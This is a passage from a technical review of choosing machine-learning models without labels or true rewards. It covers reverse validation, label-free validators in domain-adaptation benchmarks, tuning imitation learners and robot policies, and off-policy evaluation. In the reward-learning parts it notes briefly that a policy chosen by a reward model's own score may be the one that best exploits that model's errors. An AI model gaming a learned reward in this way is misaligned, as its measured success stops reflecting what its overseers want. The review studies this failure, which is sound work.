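| DANN-CA, a modified version | 77.38% | 58.57% |
| True labels | 100% | 46.43% |

The order is exactly backwards, and a perfect forward model would have come last, so the reverse model's score was a poor guide to the quality of the labels. The paper attributes this to noise in the labels, which can help a deep network generalise. Another possibility is that pseudo-labels from a model trained on Amazon images pass on some of that model's way of classifying, which helps on Amazon images even where the labels are wrong for the webcam images.

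Some pairs of datasets are also much harder to adapt between in one direction than the other. Ganin and colleagues found that DANN raised accuracy from 54.9% to 73.9% when it moved from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to MNIST (plain handwritten digits), but failed to improve on about 25% in the opposite direction. Reverse validation of a model for the first task would require adapting from MNIST back to SVHN, and every candidate might fail at that, even a good one.

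A strong reverse learner can also fail to distinguish a good candidate from a worse one. Suppose one candidate labels 95% of each kind of drawing correctly and another only 70%, with random mistakes. A reverse model that learns the most common label for each kind will score equally well with both.

Ganin and colleagues got better results when the reverse network started from the forward network's weights. This helps a weak reverse learner, but the forward network has already learned from the true source labels, and the reverse network can keep some of what it learned regardless of the pseudo-labels. In the extreme case, a reverse network that hardly trains would score well because the forward network classified the source well.

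### What the second run costs

Reverse validation doubles the number of training runs, and only half of the resulting models are usable. It also gives one score per run, so it can choose the learning rate but not the checkpoint. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) compares a million checkpoints but leaves out reverse validation for this reason. Musgrave et al. trained each algorithm with 100 settings per task and saved 20 checkpoints from each run. Reverse validation would need 100 extra runs to score the settings, and 2,000 to score every checkpoint.

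Even Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation only for their small networks. For the deep networks that classified images, they thought searching over settings would take too much computation, so they used fixed schedules.

Some versions require less training. *Hidden Covariate Shift* (2019) keeps the features and importance weights from the forward run and fits only a new classifier to the pseudo-labels, weighting each example by 1/w instead of w. *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* trains no second network. One of its scores comes from classifying each source image by the pseudo-labels of the five target images with the most similar features, so it could also be used to evaluate checkpoints. For twelve car-recognition systems, choosing models by this score gave accuracy 1.9 points lower on average, and 4.7 points lower at worst, than choosing by about five labelled target images per class. Both methods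 reuse the forward model's features, so if those features match cats with dogs, the check will repeat the mistake.

### A version for reward learning

The same loop can be built for reward learning. What follows is a construction by analogy, and none of the experiments above tested it:

1. Hold out part of the human feedback and learn a reward from the rest.
2. Train a policy on the learned reward.
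3. Record the policy's behaviour and infer a second reward from it, as if the policy were a human demonstrator.
4. Check how well the second reward predicts the held-out feedback.

For the team with the summariser, it is possible to work out what this would measure. Taking logarithms of the formula for the ideal policy under a drift penalty, and rearranging, gives

r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

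Here r̂(y) is the learned reward for summary y, π the ideal policy, π₀ the original model and β the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for all summaries of one document, so it cancels out of every comparison. The probabilities of the summaries under π and π₀ are therefore enough to recover the learned reward's preferences exactly. The second reward then makes the same predictions as the first, so its score in step 4 is the first reward's held-out accuracy. Reward model B would score 90% again, however many quotations its policy invents.

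The round trip can therefore reveal only what is lost between the first reward and the second. If the second reward predicts the feedback much worse than the first did, the policy may have trained either badly or too well. Suppose that the learned reward is perfect and the team trains without a drift penalty, so that the policy always writes the best possible summary. Its behaviour shows which summary is best but not how the others rank, so many rewards fit it. If only 50 of 1,000 held-out pairs contain a summary like the policy's, the second reward might get those 50 right and guess on the rest. Its accuracy would then be 52.5%, and the learned reward would fail the test despite being perfect.

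A reward that reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes would pass reverse validation. Suppose a person steers a delivery robot down a corridor, which takes 30 seconds, because they wrongly believe the door on the 10-second route is locked. All the demonstrations use the corridor. The learned reward penalises going through the door, and the policy trained on it takes the corridor too. The second reward, inferred from that policy, also favours the corridor and predicts every held-out demonstration, even though the robot wastes 20 seconds on each trip.

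The true objective is fast delivery, and a policy trained on it would use the door. A reward inferred from that policy's behaviour would predict none of the held-out routes. The test would reject the correct reward and accept the mistaken one. Demonstrations from someone who knows the door is open would distinguish the two rewards, but repeating the loop with the original demonstrations would not.

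## How well do label-free validators choose models in large trials?

Reverse validation needs an extra training run for every setting. Several other validators instead need only the candidate's output on data the team already has, so researchers can score every checkpoint. Most of them measure how confident or orderly a model's answers are on the unlabelled target data, on the assumption that accurate models give confident and orderly answers.

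### The scores and the models that fool them

The simplest score is source accuracy. The team with labelled photographs and unlabelled drawings of animals would measure accuracy on held-out photographs and assume that the drawings are similar enough for the models to rank in the same order on them. A model that recognises every photograph would get a perfect score even if it only guessed on the drawings.

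Prediction entropy measures uncertainty on the target. For each drawing, the model gives a probability pⱼ to each class j, and the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when it gives every class the same probability. The validator averages the entropy over all the drawings, and a lower average is a better score. A model that labels every drawing a cat with probability 1 therefore gets the best possible score.

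Information maximisation adds a term to catch that failure:

H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the prediction for drawing i, N is the number of drawings, and p̄ is the average prediction. The first term is high when the model uses all classes equally often, and the second is low when its predictions are confident, so higher scores are better.

The nuclear norm has a similar purpose. It is the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix, which has one row per drawing and one column per class. The singular values are the amounts by which the matrix stretches space in its main directions. If the model is certain about every drawing, the norm is the sum of the square roots of the number of drawings the model assigns to each class, which is largest when every class gets the same number.

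For 50 cats and 50 dogs, the three scores are:

| Model's answers | Accuracy | Entropy (lower is better) | Information maximisation | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, certain | 100% | 0 | 0.69 | 14.1 |
| All correct, 90% confident | 100% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 12.7 |
| Cats and dogs swapped, certain | 0% | 0 | 0.69 | 14.1 |
| Everything a cat, certain | 50% | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Undecided on every drawing | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 7.1 |

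All three scores rank a model that is certain but always wrong above one that is always right but slightly less certain. Information maximisation and the nuclear norm are also higher when predictions are spread evenly across classes. If the target has 90 cats and 10 dogs, a perfect model gets an information-maximisation score of 0.33, while a model that mislabels 40 of the cats as dogs gets 0.69.

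Soft neighbourhood density uses the network's features instead of its answers. It measures how similar each drawing's features are to those of every other drawing, turns the similarities into probabilities, and averages their entropy. A high value means each drawing has many close neighbours, which can indicate well-formed groups. But a network that gives all 100 drawings identical features gets the maximum score, log 99 = 4.6, while one that forms two tight groups of 50 scores about log 49 = 3.9.

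The last type of score measures how well clusters of the network's features match its predicted classes. If the features and predictions both separate ink drawings from pencil drawings, the match is perfect, but the accuracy may be no better than chance. Swapping the names of the classes doesn't change this score either.

### The 2021 trial

In 2021, Musgrave and colleagues used 11 transfer tasks to test three of these validators: information maximisation, soft neighbourhood density, and deep embedded validation, which reweights errors on the source. They recorded the validation score, source accuracy and true target accuracy 1.36 million times during training. Because soft neighbourhood density seemed to be inversely related to accuracy, they also tested it with its ranking reversed.

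They first let each validator choose everything: the algorithm, the settings and the checkpoint. They then repeated the selection after discarding every model with less than 98% of the unadapted model's source accuracy. (The unadapted model trains only on the source.) The averages over the 11 tasks are:

| Validator | Accuracy of chosen model, no filter | With filter | Best model available |
|---|---|---|---|
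| Information maximisation | 68.2% | 68.7% | 82.6% |
| Deep embedded validation | 3.1% | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 3.2% | 3.2% | 82.2% |
| Soft neighbourhood density, reversed | 44.2% | 63.8% | 82.2% |

Without the filter, deep embedded validation chose models at chance level on ten of the 11 tasks and below chance on the other. Its correction for uneven weights divides by their variance, so nearly equal weights can produce extreme scores that cause a useless model to be chosen. The filter removes most such models. It did not help soft neighbourhood density, which still chose chance-level models on all 11 tasks. Those models had passed the filter, so a network can evidently stay accurate on the source while failing completely on the target.

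Even with the filter, the best validator scored about 14 points below oracle selection. On most tasks, this gap was larger than the best method's lead over DANN when the same researchers re-ran published methods. The unadapted model averaged 71.5% on other images from the same target domains, so choosing a model with any of these validators would on average have been worse than not adapting the model at all. The filter also relied partly on the oracle, because Musgrave and colleagues set its 98% threshold by looking at the models with the best target accuracy.

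The results were better when the algorithm was fixed and the validator chose only settings and checkpoints. Information maximisation then lost an average of 2.6 points with the RTN algorithm and 9.3 with DANN, while deep embedded validation lost 11.0 with RTN and 5.5 with DANN. For many of these averages, the losses varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points for deep embedded validation with RTN.

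Musgrave and colleagues also removed every model that was less accurate on the target than the unadapted model, which a user without target labels could not do. Among the remaining models, the average rank correlation between validation score and accuracy was below 0.3. Narrowing the range of candidates tends to lower any correlation, but these are the models that a user most needs to tell apart.

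### Why ordinary rank correlation misleads

Across all models, deep embedded validation had an average rank correlation with accuracy of 0.40, but the models it chose were useless. This can happen because rank correlation counts every candidate equally, while a user takes only the top one.

Suppose a validator ranks 100 candidates perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. The rank correlation is still 0.94. For their next trial, in 2022, Musgrave and colleagues therefore used a weighted version, in which each candidate's weight is

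w = (max(rank by score, rank by accuracy) / highest rank)²

Ranks count up from 1 for the worst candidate. A candidate ranked top by either measure has a weight of 1, and one in the middle by both has a weight of about a quarter. Overrating a bad model or underrating a good one therefore lowers the weighted correlation more than misordering two mediocre ones. When prediction entropy was used to rank models adapted from photographs to artworks, the ordinary correlation was 0.85 but the weighted one was 0.25, because models with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had about the same entropy score.

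The weighted version still penalizes a single disastrous choice only slightly. In the example with 100 candidates, it falls only to 0.84, because the worst model carries about 3% of the total weight. The 2022 trial had at least 20,000 checkpoints per task, so one bad choice would hardly affect the figure. It therefore matters that the researchers also report the accuracy of the models each validator chose, averaged over its five highest-scoring training runs.

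### The 2022 trial

Musgrave and colleagues tested 35 variants of eight validators on a million checkpoints from ten algorithms across 31 tasks. Three of the validators were new: the nuclear norm, the match between clusters and predictions, and a version of deep embedded validation that rescales the weights to prevent extreme scores.

The weighted correlations below are averages over tasks. DomainNet126 is a collection of clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches.

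| Validator | Office31 and OfficeHome (18 tasks) | DomainNet126 (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, held-out images | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Deep embedded validation, rescaled | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Clusters match predictions, source and target | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Clusters match predictions, target only | −0.21 | −0.46 |
| Nuclear norm, target | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Entropy, target | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Deep embedded validation, original | −0.03 | 0.29 |
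| Soft neighbourhood density | −0.84 | −0.93 |

Source accuracy, the simplest validator, ranked first on Office31 and OfficeHome and had the highest average for six of the ten algorithms. The rescaled version of deep embedded validation limits each example to at most twice the average weight, which keeps it close to source accuracy and probably explains why it did well on those datasets.

Small changes in a validator's design greatly affected its performance. The match between clusters and predictions was one of the best validators when it included source images and one of the worst when it didn't. A user without target labels couldn't have discovered this. They also wouldn't have known to reverse soft neighbourhood density, and the 2021 trial suggests that reversing it wouldn't have helped enough.

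On DomainNet126, source accuracy ranked most checkpoints sensibly but systematically put the unadapted model first. For six of the algorithms, selecting by source accuracy therefore gave almost exactly the unadapted model's accuracy on all 12 tasks. With DANN, this meant missing the average gain of 6.9 points over the unadapted model that oracle selection would have achieved.

Over the 30 tasks in these three collections, the unadapted model averaged 61.9%. The best combination paired MCC, an algorithm that discourages confusion between classes, with a validator that selects models by the match between clusters and predictions. It averaged 68.6%, only 2.3 points below oracle selection. Three other algorithms reached 64.5% to 66.5% with their best validators. The six algorithms for which source accuracy was the best validator averaged between 59.8% and 62.2%, little or no gain over the unadapted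 model.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Musgrave and colleagues used the true accuracies to pair each algorithm with its best validator. A user can rely on their published recommendations only if the new task resembles those in the trial. The recommended combinations did worse than the unadapted model on the remaining task, which goes from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds and which the researchers left out of the averages as an outlier. The unadapted model scored 57.6%, while the three recommended combinations scored 49.9%, 24.8% and 22.0%. DANN could have reached 92.2% with oracle selection, but source accuracy chose the unadapted model again.

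### Beyond images

Both trials used only images and neural networks. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) also tested text, tables and brain signals in *SKADA-Bench*, mostly with simpler methods that work on 30 to 253 features per example. They split the data twice, once to choose settings and once to measure the result, and compared the realistic validators with one that uses labels. The table shows how closely each validator's scores follow a straight-line relationship with target accuracy, measured by Pearson correlation.

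| Validator | Target labels needed | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on target labels | Yes | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | No | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | No | 0.56 |
| MixVal | No | 0.34 |
| Entropy, soft neighbourhood density, deep embedded validation | No | 0.06 or less |

MixVal blends pairs of target examples and checks whether the model's answers on the blends are consistent with its answers on the originals. Circular validation, a form of reverse validation that the 2021 and 2022 trials left out, was the best realistic scorer for 10 of the 20 simpler methods. Importance weighting also did fairly well, which fits its better record with low-dimensional data.

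These correlations pool results from different datasets, so they partly measure whether a validator can tell an easy dataset from a hard one. That ability doesn't help a user with only one dataset. Pooling may also understate how well entropy works, because its maximum rises from 0.69 with two classes to 4.2 with 65.

Even with the two best realistic validators, a score close to 1 could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. Some adaptation methods lost up to 10% accuracy when Lalou and colleagues replaced the label-based validator with a realistic one. They suggest that these methods may have more hyperparameters or be more sensitive to them. Simple linear methods were the most dependable. The one with the best average rank, which aligns the source with the target by a linear map, averaged 71% on the eight real datasets, compared with 65% without adaptation. As in the 2022 trial,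 the researchers chose the realistic validator for each method by the resulting accuracy on the target, so a user should expect somewhat worse results.

### Stability and agreement

Some label-free validators work well on narrower problems. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, choose a checkpoint for a network trained with some wrong labels. After each pass through the data, they count how many training examples have changed predicted label since the previous pass. This count usually falls while the network learns general patterns and rises when it starts to memorise wrong labels. They smooth the count and stop at its first low point.

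The chosen checkpoint was within one point of the best in all the main tests, which covered different datasets, networks and kinds of label error. On small photographs with 40% of labels randomly wrong, ordinary training reached 81.6% with this rule. Holding out 5% of the data for validation gave 80.3%, and holding out 30% gave 77.4%, partly because less data remained for training.

The rule could be useful for reward models, since annotators sometimes click the wrong answer. But it depends on mistakes being harder to learn than correct labels. If annotators consistently prefer confident wording, a reward model would probably learn that simple pattern well before the count began to rise.

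Another approach scores a model by its agreement with a trusted one. Zhou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Modalities*, adapt satellite-image models to new sensors for which they have no labels. The new model learns partly by imitating the answers of the existing model, its teacher. To select checkpoints and settings, they multiply the new model's agreement with the teacher by its performance on labelled images from the old sensor. This product tracked test performance reasonably well.

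It is easy to see when agreement is a good guide. Wherever the teacher is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing, so

|accuracy − agreement| ≤ teacher's error rate

One of the teachers in the experiments was 98.6% accurate, so agreement with it could differ from accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. With a teacher that is 60% accurate, the difference could reach 40 points. The new model learned from the same teacher, so it probably shares some of the teacher's mistakes, and those count as successes in the agreement score. When a new model improves on its teacher, as happened in several of the experiments, agreement can't show the improvement.

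### What carries over to reward learning

These trials tested classifiers, so their numbers don't transfer to reward models, but some of the same failures occur. Confidence is a particularly poor guide to a reward model's quality, because multiplying every score by ten brings the entropy of the model's predictions close to zero without changing any of its preferences.

Reversing the sign of every score is a worse problem, because it turns each probability p into 1 − p and leaves the entropy the same. Information maximisation doesn't help either, because when the order within each pair is random, the average prediction is about 50% for any reward model. Both validators therefore give a reward model and its exact opposite the same score. Held-out comparisons easily distinguish the two models, so a team that has them should use confidence scores only as a supplement, if at all.

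A validator that resembles a training objective also tends to favour models trained on that objective. Source accuracy ranked the unadapted model first on DomainNet126, and that model was trained only for source accuracy. The evidence on the nuclear norm is weaker. On Office31 and OfficeHome, its weighted correlation with accuracy was 0.43 among models trained to maximise it and 0.92 among models trained on pseudo-labels. But the correlation was only 0.38 for a third algorithm that doesn't maximise the nuclear norm, so the training objective may not explain the 0.43.

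In reward learning, the corresponding mistake is to train policies on a reward model and then choose between them by that model's score. This may select the policy that best exploits the reward model's errors. The InstructGPT paper also chose between candidates by reward-model score, but this was less risky because the candidates hadn't been trained against the reward model.

A team could try to learn which validators to trust from other tasks where it knows the answers. Ensemble-based model selection does this for domain adaptation. It uses a task with target labels to fit a formula that predicts target accuracy from five signals, including entropy, source accuracy and how well the features cluster. But Musgrave and colleagues point out that the team wouldn't know whether the formula holds for its own task. A formula fitted to object photographs could fail on digits, and a reward-learning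 team that calibrates its validator on summaries of news articles would face the same uncertainty with medical records.

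## Can an imitation learner be tuned without seeing the reward?

A team can validate candidate imitation learners by comparing their behaviour with the expert's. Hussenot and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They trained more than 10,000 agents and measured how well the agents performed when selected without seeing the true reward.

### The experiment

The experiments used three algorithms. Behavioural cloning trains the agent to predict the expert's action in a given state. It needs no practice in the environment, but small mistakes can take the agent into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger ones. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Primal Wasserstein imitation has no discriminator and rewards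 the agent for keeping its states and actions close to the expert's.

All nine tasks were simulated. In five, robots of different shapes had to run, walk or hop. In the other four, a robotic hand had to turn a pen, move an object, open a door or hammer a nail. The agents learned from 11 demonstrations per locomotion task and 20 per hand task, with five more held out for validation.

For each algorithm and task, the researchers trained agents with 100 random settings for each of five random seeds. They then simulated 100 users. Each user drew 25 of the settings, chose one with a validator, and received the chosen agent's true reward. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

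They compared four kinds of validator with the true reward:

- **Action error** is the mean squared difference between the agent's action and the expert's in states from the demonstrations. It doesn't require running the agent.
- **State distance** compares the states that the agent visits with those in the demonstrations. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the agent's states would have to move, on average, to coincide with the expert's.
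- **The novelty score** uses two small neural networks with random starting weights. One stays fixed, and the other learns to predict its output on the expert's states. If the prediction is poor on the agent's states, the agent has probably gone somewhere unfamiliar.
- **The imitation return** is the total reward that the agent earns under the reward it learned from the demonstrations.

### What the simulated users got

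State distance was the best validator for all three algorithms. When it was used to choose the algorithm as well as the settings, the agents did about as well as the expert in both groups of tasks. It also worked for early stopping, which usually improved the results further. Validating on training demonstrations instead of held-out ones made little difference, so Hussenot and colleagues suggest that it may be better to train on all of them.

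Action error did worse. It tended to favour behavioural cloning even when another algorithm was better, because behavioural cloning is trained to minimise that error. The novelty score worked well for locomotion but less well for the hand, whose starting conditions vary more.

For tuning, the imitation return was usually worse than action error. In adversarial imitation, the reward for each step depends on D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert. Among other settings, Hussenot and colleagues varied the formula for this reward, using log D, −log(1 − D), and log D − log(1 − D). Suppose three agents copy the expert perfectly, one under each formula, so that D is 0.5 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, their returns would be −693, 693 and 0.

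Returns aren't comparable even under a single formula, because each agent has its own discriminator, which keeps changing. With −log(1 − D), a fairly good agent whose discriminator gives D = 0.1 receives 0.11 per step, while a very poor agent whose discriminator has learned nothing, and so gives D = 0.5, receives 0.69. Primal Wasserstein imitation avoids this problem, but one of its settings multiplies the reward by between 0.5 and 10, so two identical policies can have returns that differ by a factor of twenty.

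On the hand tasks, all three algorithms did much better when tuned on the true reward than when tuned with any of the other validators. A researcher who tuned one of these algorithms on the reward would therefore have substantially overstated how well it would perform for a user who can't see the reward.

Selection on the true reward also produced agents that beat the expert they had copied, for example with behavioural cloning on the pen task. Hussenot and colleagues write that this "should not happen" and call it an artifact of the selection process. Some imitation errors happen to raise the reward, and selecting by reward favours agents that make them. This probably explains most of the improvement, but a policy can also be genuinely better than the expert if it always takes the expert's average action, because that leaves out the expert's random slips.

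State distance can score an agent that fails the task better than one that succeeds, although these averages don't show it. The measure weights every coordinate of the state equally, after adjusting for how much each one varies. Suppose a state has 40 coordinates, three of which give the position of a ball that the hand must move. One agent moves its hand perfectly but leaves the ball behind, with an error of 2 standard deviations in each of the ball's three coordinates, so its distance from the expert is √(3 × 2²) = 3.5. Another agent delivers the ball perfectly, but its hand movement is off by 0.6 standard deviations in each of the other 37 coordinates, so its distance is larger, at √(37 × 0.6²) = 3.6.

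### Borrowing settings from another task

A team could instead tune on a similar task whose reward it knows and reuse the settings. Hussenot and colleagues tested every pair of the nine tasks. Averaging their results by group gives these scores:

| Algorithm and test tasks | Settings tuned on the same task | On another task in the group | On a task in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, locomotion | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
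| Behavioural cloning, hand | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial, locomotion | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial, hand | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Wasserstein, locomotion | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Wasserstein, hand | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

For behavioural cloning, settings from locomotion worked well on the hand tasks, but settings from the hand tasks did badly on locomotion. (The paper's text gives the opposite direction, but its numbers clearly support this one.) For the other two algorithms, settings from locomotion transferred badly. A team would have had trouble predicting this difference, and similarity between tasks did not reliably indicate which settings would transfer. With adversarial imitation, the humanoid robot scored 1.10 with settings tuned on its own task but no more than 0.31 with settings from any other task, including the four other locomotion tasks.

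Tuning on several tasks at once helped, but settings tuned on all the other tasks in a group still did worse on average than settings chosen by state distance on the task itself. Reusing settings from other tasks is therefore mainly useful for teams that lack the resources to tune on each new task.

Settings may not even transfer between two sets of demonstrations of the same task. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained over 500,000 agents and compared human demonstrations with ones from trained agents. On the door and hammer tasks, the best reward formula differed between the two kinds of demonstration. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as its states generally helped with demonstrations from trained agents and hurt with human ones. The human data covered only these two tasks, but all the demonstrations in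 the validator study came from trained agents, so its results may not hold for human demonstrations.

### Human demonstrations and real robots

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained robot policies on human demonstrations, which include pauses, mistakes and varied approaches, and tested every checkpoint in simulation. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, or the last one, gave a success rate 10% to 100% below that of the best checkpoint. Their main simulation results are for the best checkpoint, which a user without a simulator could not identify.

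For three tasks on a real arm, the researchers reused the settings from simulation and took the last checkpoint. The success rates were 96.7% for lifting a cube (100% in simulation with camera images), 73.3% for moving a can (98%) and 3.3% for hanging a tool (67.3%). The real tasks may have been harder, so the drop doesn't show how much the reused settings or the choice of checkpoint hurt performance.

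Some researchers still tune on the reward. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each setting ten times during training and kept the settings with the highest average reward in any one evaluation.

The newest evidence against action error comes from *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026). Cowling trained four types of policy to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations, and compared their action error on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 trials on a real robot. Within each type, policies with lower error succeeded more often, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among policies of one type trained on the same demonstrations, action error did not predict which would do better.

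Comparing types by their error was misleading, because types with higher error tended to succeed more often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, when a good validator would give a value near −1. The type with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, and the arm never moved in 96% of those trials. This was the main cause of the mismatch, although the comparison was also somewhat unfair because the error covered a different number of future steps for different types. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the person moved, so a policy that never starts moving does well on those frames, and no held-out frame shows what happens if the arm keeps waiting.

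Removing the pauses from the training data raised success from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70. The held-out error did not predict this improvement. For another type of policy, SmolVLA, the error predicted success well in the trials where the arm moved, with a rank correlation of −0.81. These results come from one task and one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations, but the mechanism could affect any robot that learns from recordings with pauses.

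State distance should catch an arm that never moves, because its states would all be the same. But measuring it means running every candidate on the robot, and someone watching those trials could usually just count the successes. State distance is most useful when the robot or simulator is easy to run and success is hard to judge.

### Better scores from recorded demonstrations

Two methods from 2026 try to make action error a better predictor of success without running the robot. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures the error only at decisive moments, such as a grasp, which an AI agent picks out from the video. It also adjusts for small timing differences and smooths the predicted actions as the robot would. Across 27 simulated policies, these changes strengthened the error's rank correlation with success from −0.61 to −0.87. Choosing the policy with the lowest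 ordinary error gave a success rate 42.5 points below the best, while choosing by the new score gave the best policy.

The score was less reliable on two real tasks where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations. When the task was to pull out a plug in unfamiliar surroundings, both versions of the error had a correlation of +0.40 with performance, so higher error tended to go with better performance, though only four policies were compared. A policy can score badly because it moves like the person who recorded the training demonstrations and not like the person who recorded the validation ones.

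Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, change how the errors add up. From successful demonstrations they work out how much actions normally vary in similar states, and they use this to set a threshold. An error below the threshold costs nothing. Above it, the score for that part of the action falls:

score = exp(1 − error / threshold)

An error of twice the threshold scores 0.37. After combining the parts of the action into one score per step, the metric multiplies each step's score by all the earlier ones and averages these running products. If a ten-step task has one step with a score of 0.2 and nine with a score of 1, the ordinary average is 0.92 wherever the mistake occurs. The average of the running products is 0.28 if the mistake comes at the second step and 0.84 if it comes at the ninth. Penalizing early mistakes more makes sense because a robot that goes wrong early may never reach the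 later states in the recording.

In simulation, Kim and colleagues ranked 12 checkpoints from each training run, using ten held-out demonstrations. Their score had an average rank correlation with success of 0.83, compared with −0.22 for action error (with signs set so that higher is better). It put the best checkpoint first in 44% of runs and among its top five in 95%, so it is better for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice.

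However, these results use scoring settings tuned separately for each task, which requires knowing success rates. Over three sources of validation data, the average correlation was 0.80 with tuned settings and 0.69 with the same settings for every task. The strongest competing score, from *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), measures how far an action lies outside the range of expert actions in similar states. It averaged 0.48, so the method seems to be an improvement even with shared settings.

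### Copying a flawed expert

A validator that measures resemblance to the expert can't detect an improvement on the expert. The delivery robot's demonstrator wrongly believed a door was locked, so none of the demonstrations went through it, and the robot would get a worse state distance for using it.

Mandlekar and colleagues show that the choice of expert can matter. On a simulated task of fitting a nut over a rod, one algorithm succeeded 66% of the time when it learned from their two best operators and 39% when it learned from the two worst. Hussenot and colleagues leave flawed demonstrations to future work.

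A team can get further by inferring what the expert was trying to do. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations:

1. Assume that the person usually picks good actions, with a probability proportional to exp(β × value of the action). A higher β means fewer mistakes.
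2. Draw many possible rewards, favouring those that make the demonstrations likely.
3. For each one, compute the robot's regret as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one. If the best policy earns 10, a random one 0 and the robot 9, this is 0.1.
4. Find a level that the regret stays below for 95% of the rewards, with a margin for having drawn only a limited number.
5. Stop asking for demonstrations when this level falls below the user's limit.

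A redundant demonstration hardly narrows the range of possible rewards, so the robot keeps asking for more. Earlier guarantees would have required over 1.6 million demonstrations to limit regret to 0.1 in a small grid world. In a similar grid, the new bound on regret came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

A held-out check stops when the robot's policy matches every demonstration set aside. In a study with 11 people, this check needed demonstrations in 64% of states in a grid world and 60% in a driving task, while the new test needed them in 22% and 25%. Participants rated the new test's policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In simulation, the new test wrongly declared the demonstrations sufficient less than 5% of the time, as long as fewer than about a fifth of them were flawed.

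The same calculation works for any policy, so a team could also use it to choose the candidate with the lowest bound on regret. Trinh and colleagues didn't test this. The bound would depend on their model of the person, in which mistakes are random and the reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already knows. A robot learning from the demonstrator who avoids the unlocked door could therefore report low regret while still taking the slow route.

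## Can off-policy evaluation choose the best policy from logged data?

A company that runs delivery robots may have a log of every trip, recording where the robot was, what it did and whether the parcel arrived on time. If punctual delivery is what customers want, this log contains true rewards for past behaviour. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate how well a new policy would do, without running it.

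Most of the evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies entirely from logs. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that most papers in the field tune hyperparameters by running the trained policies in the environment, which is a form of oracle selection.

### Three ways to estimate a policy's value

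Importance sampling gives each logged trajectory a weight, which is the product of one ratio per step:

W = ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

estimated value = (1/n) Σ WᵢGᵢ

Here π is the new policy, π_b is the policy that produced the log, and G is a trajectory's total reward. The chance that an action leads from one state to another is the same under both policies, so it cancels, and the company doesn't need a model of the streets. The estimate is right on average if the company knows the logging probabilities and the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

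Importance sampling becomes unreliable over many decisions because it multiplies the probability ratios from each one to get a trip's weight. Suppose the old policy turned left or right at random at each of 20 junctions, and the new policy always makes one particular turn at each. A logged trip matches the new policy with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching trip has a weight of 1,048,576, and every other trip has a weight of zero. With a million logged trips, there is a 39% chance that none match, in which case the estimated value is zero however good the policy is. If exactly one trip matches and its parcel was on time, the estimated on-time rate is 105%.

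The amount of logged data needed falls quickly as the two policies become more similar. If the old policy makes the new one's choice 90% of the time, 12% of logged trips still match the new policy after 20 junctions, but only one in 38,000 does after 100.

A common refinement of importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions that came before it, which helps when rewards arrive early. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this on two simulated problems. In a bicycle-balancing problem, where the first non-zero reward usually came after nearly 100 steps, the method gave almost every policy an estimate of zero. It did much better on a mobile-health problem with frequent rewards and episodes of 25 steps.

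Fitted Q evaluation avoids the product by learning a value function q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the new policy from then on. It works backwards from the last step, starting with a value of zero after the end:

qₕ = the function f that minimises the average of [f(s, a) − r − qₕ₊₁(s′, π(s′))]²

At the last step, this is an ordinary regression that predicts the reward. At each earlier step, the regression predicts the reward plus the value just estimated for the next state s′. The policy's estimated value is q₀ at the starting state.

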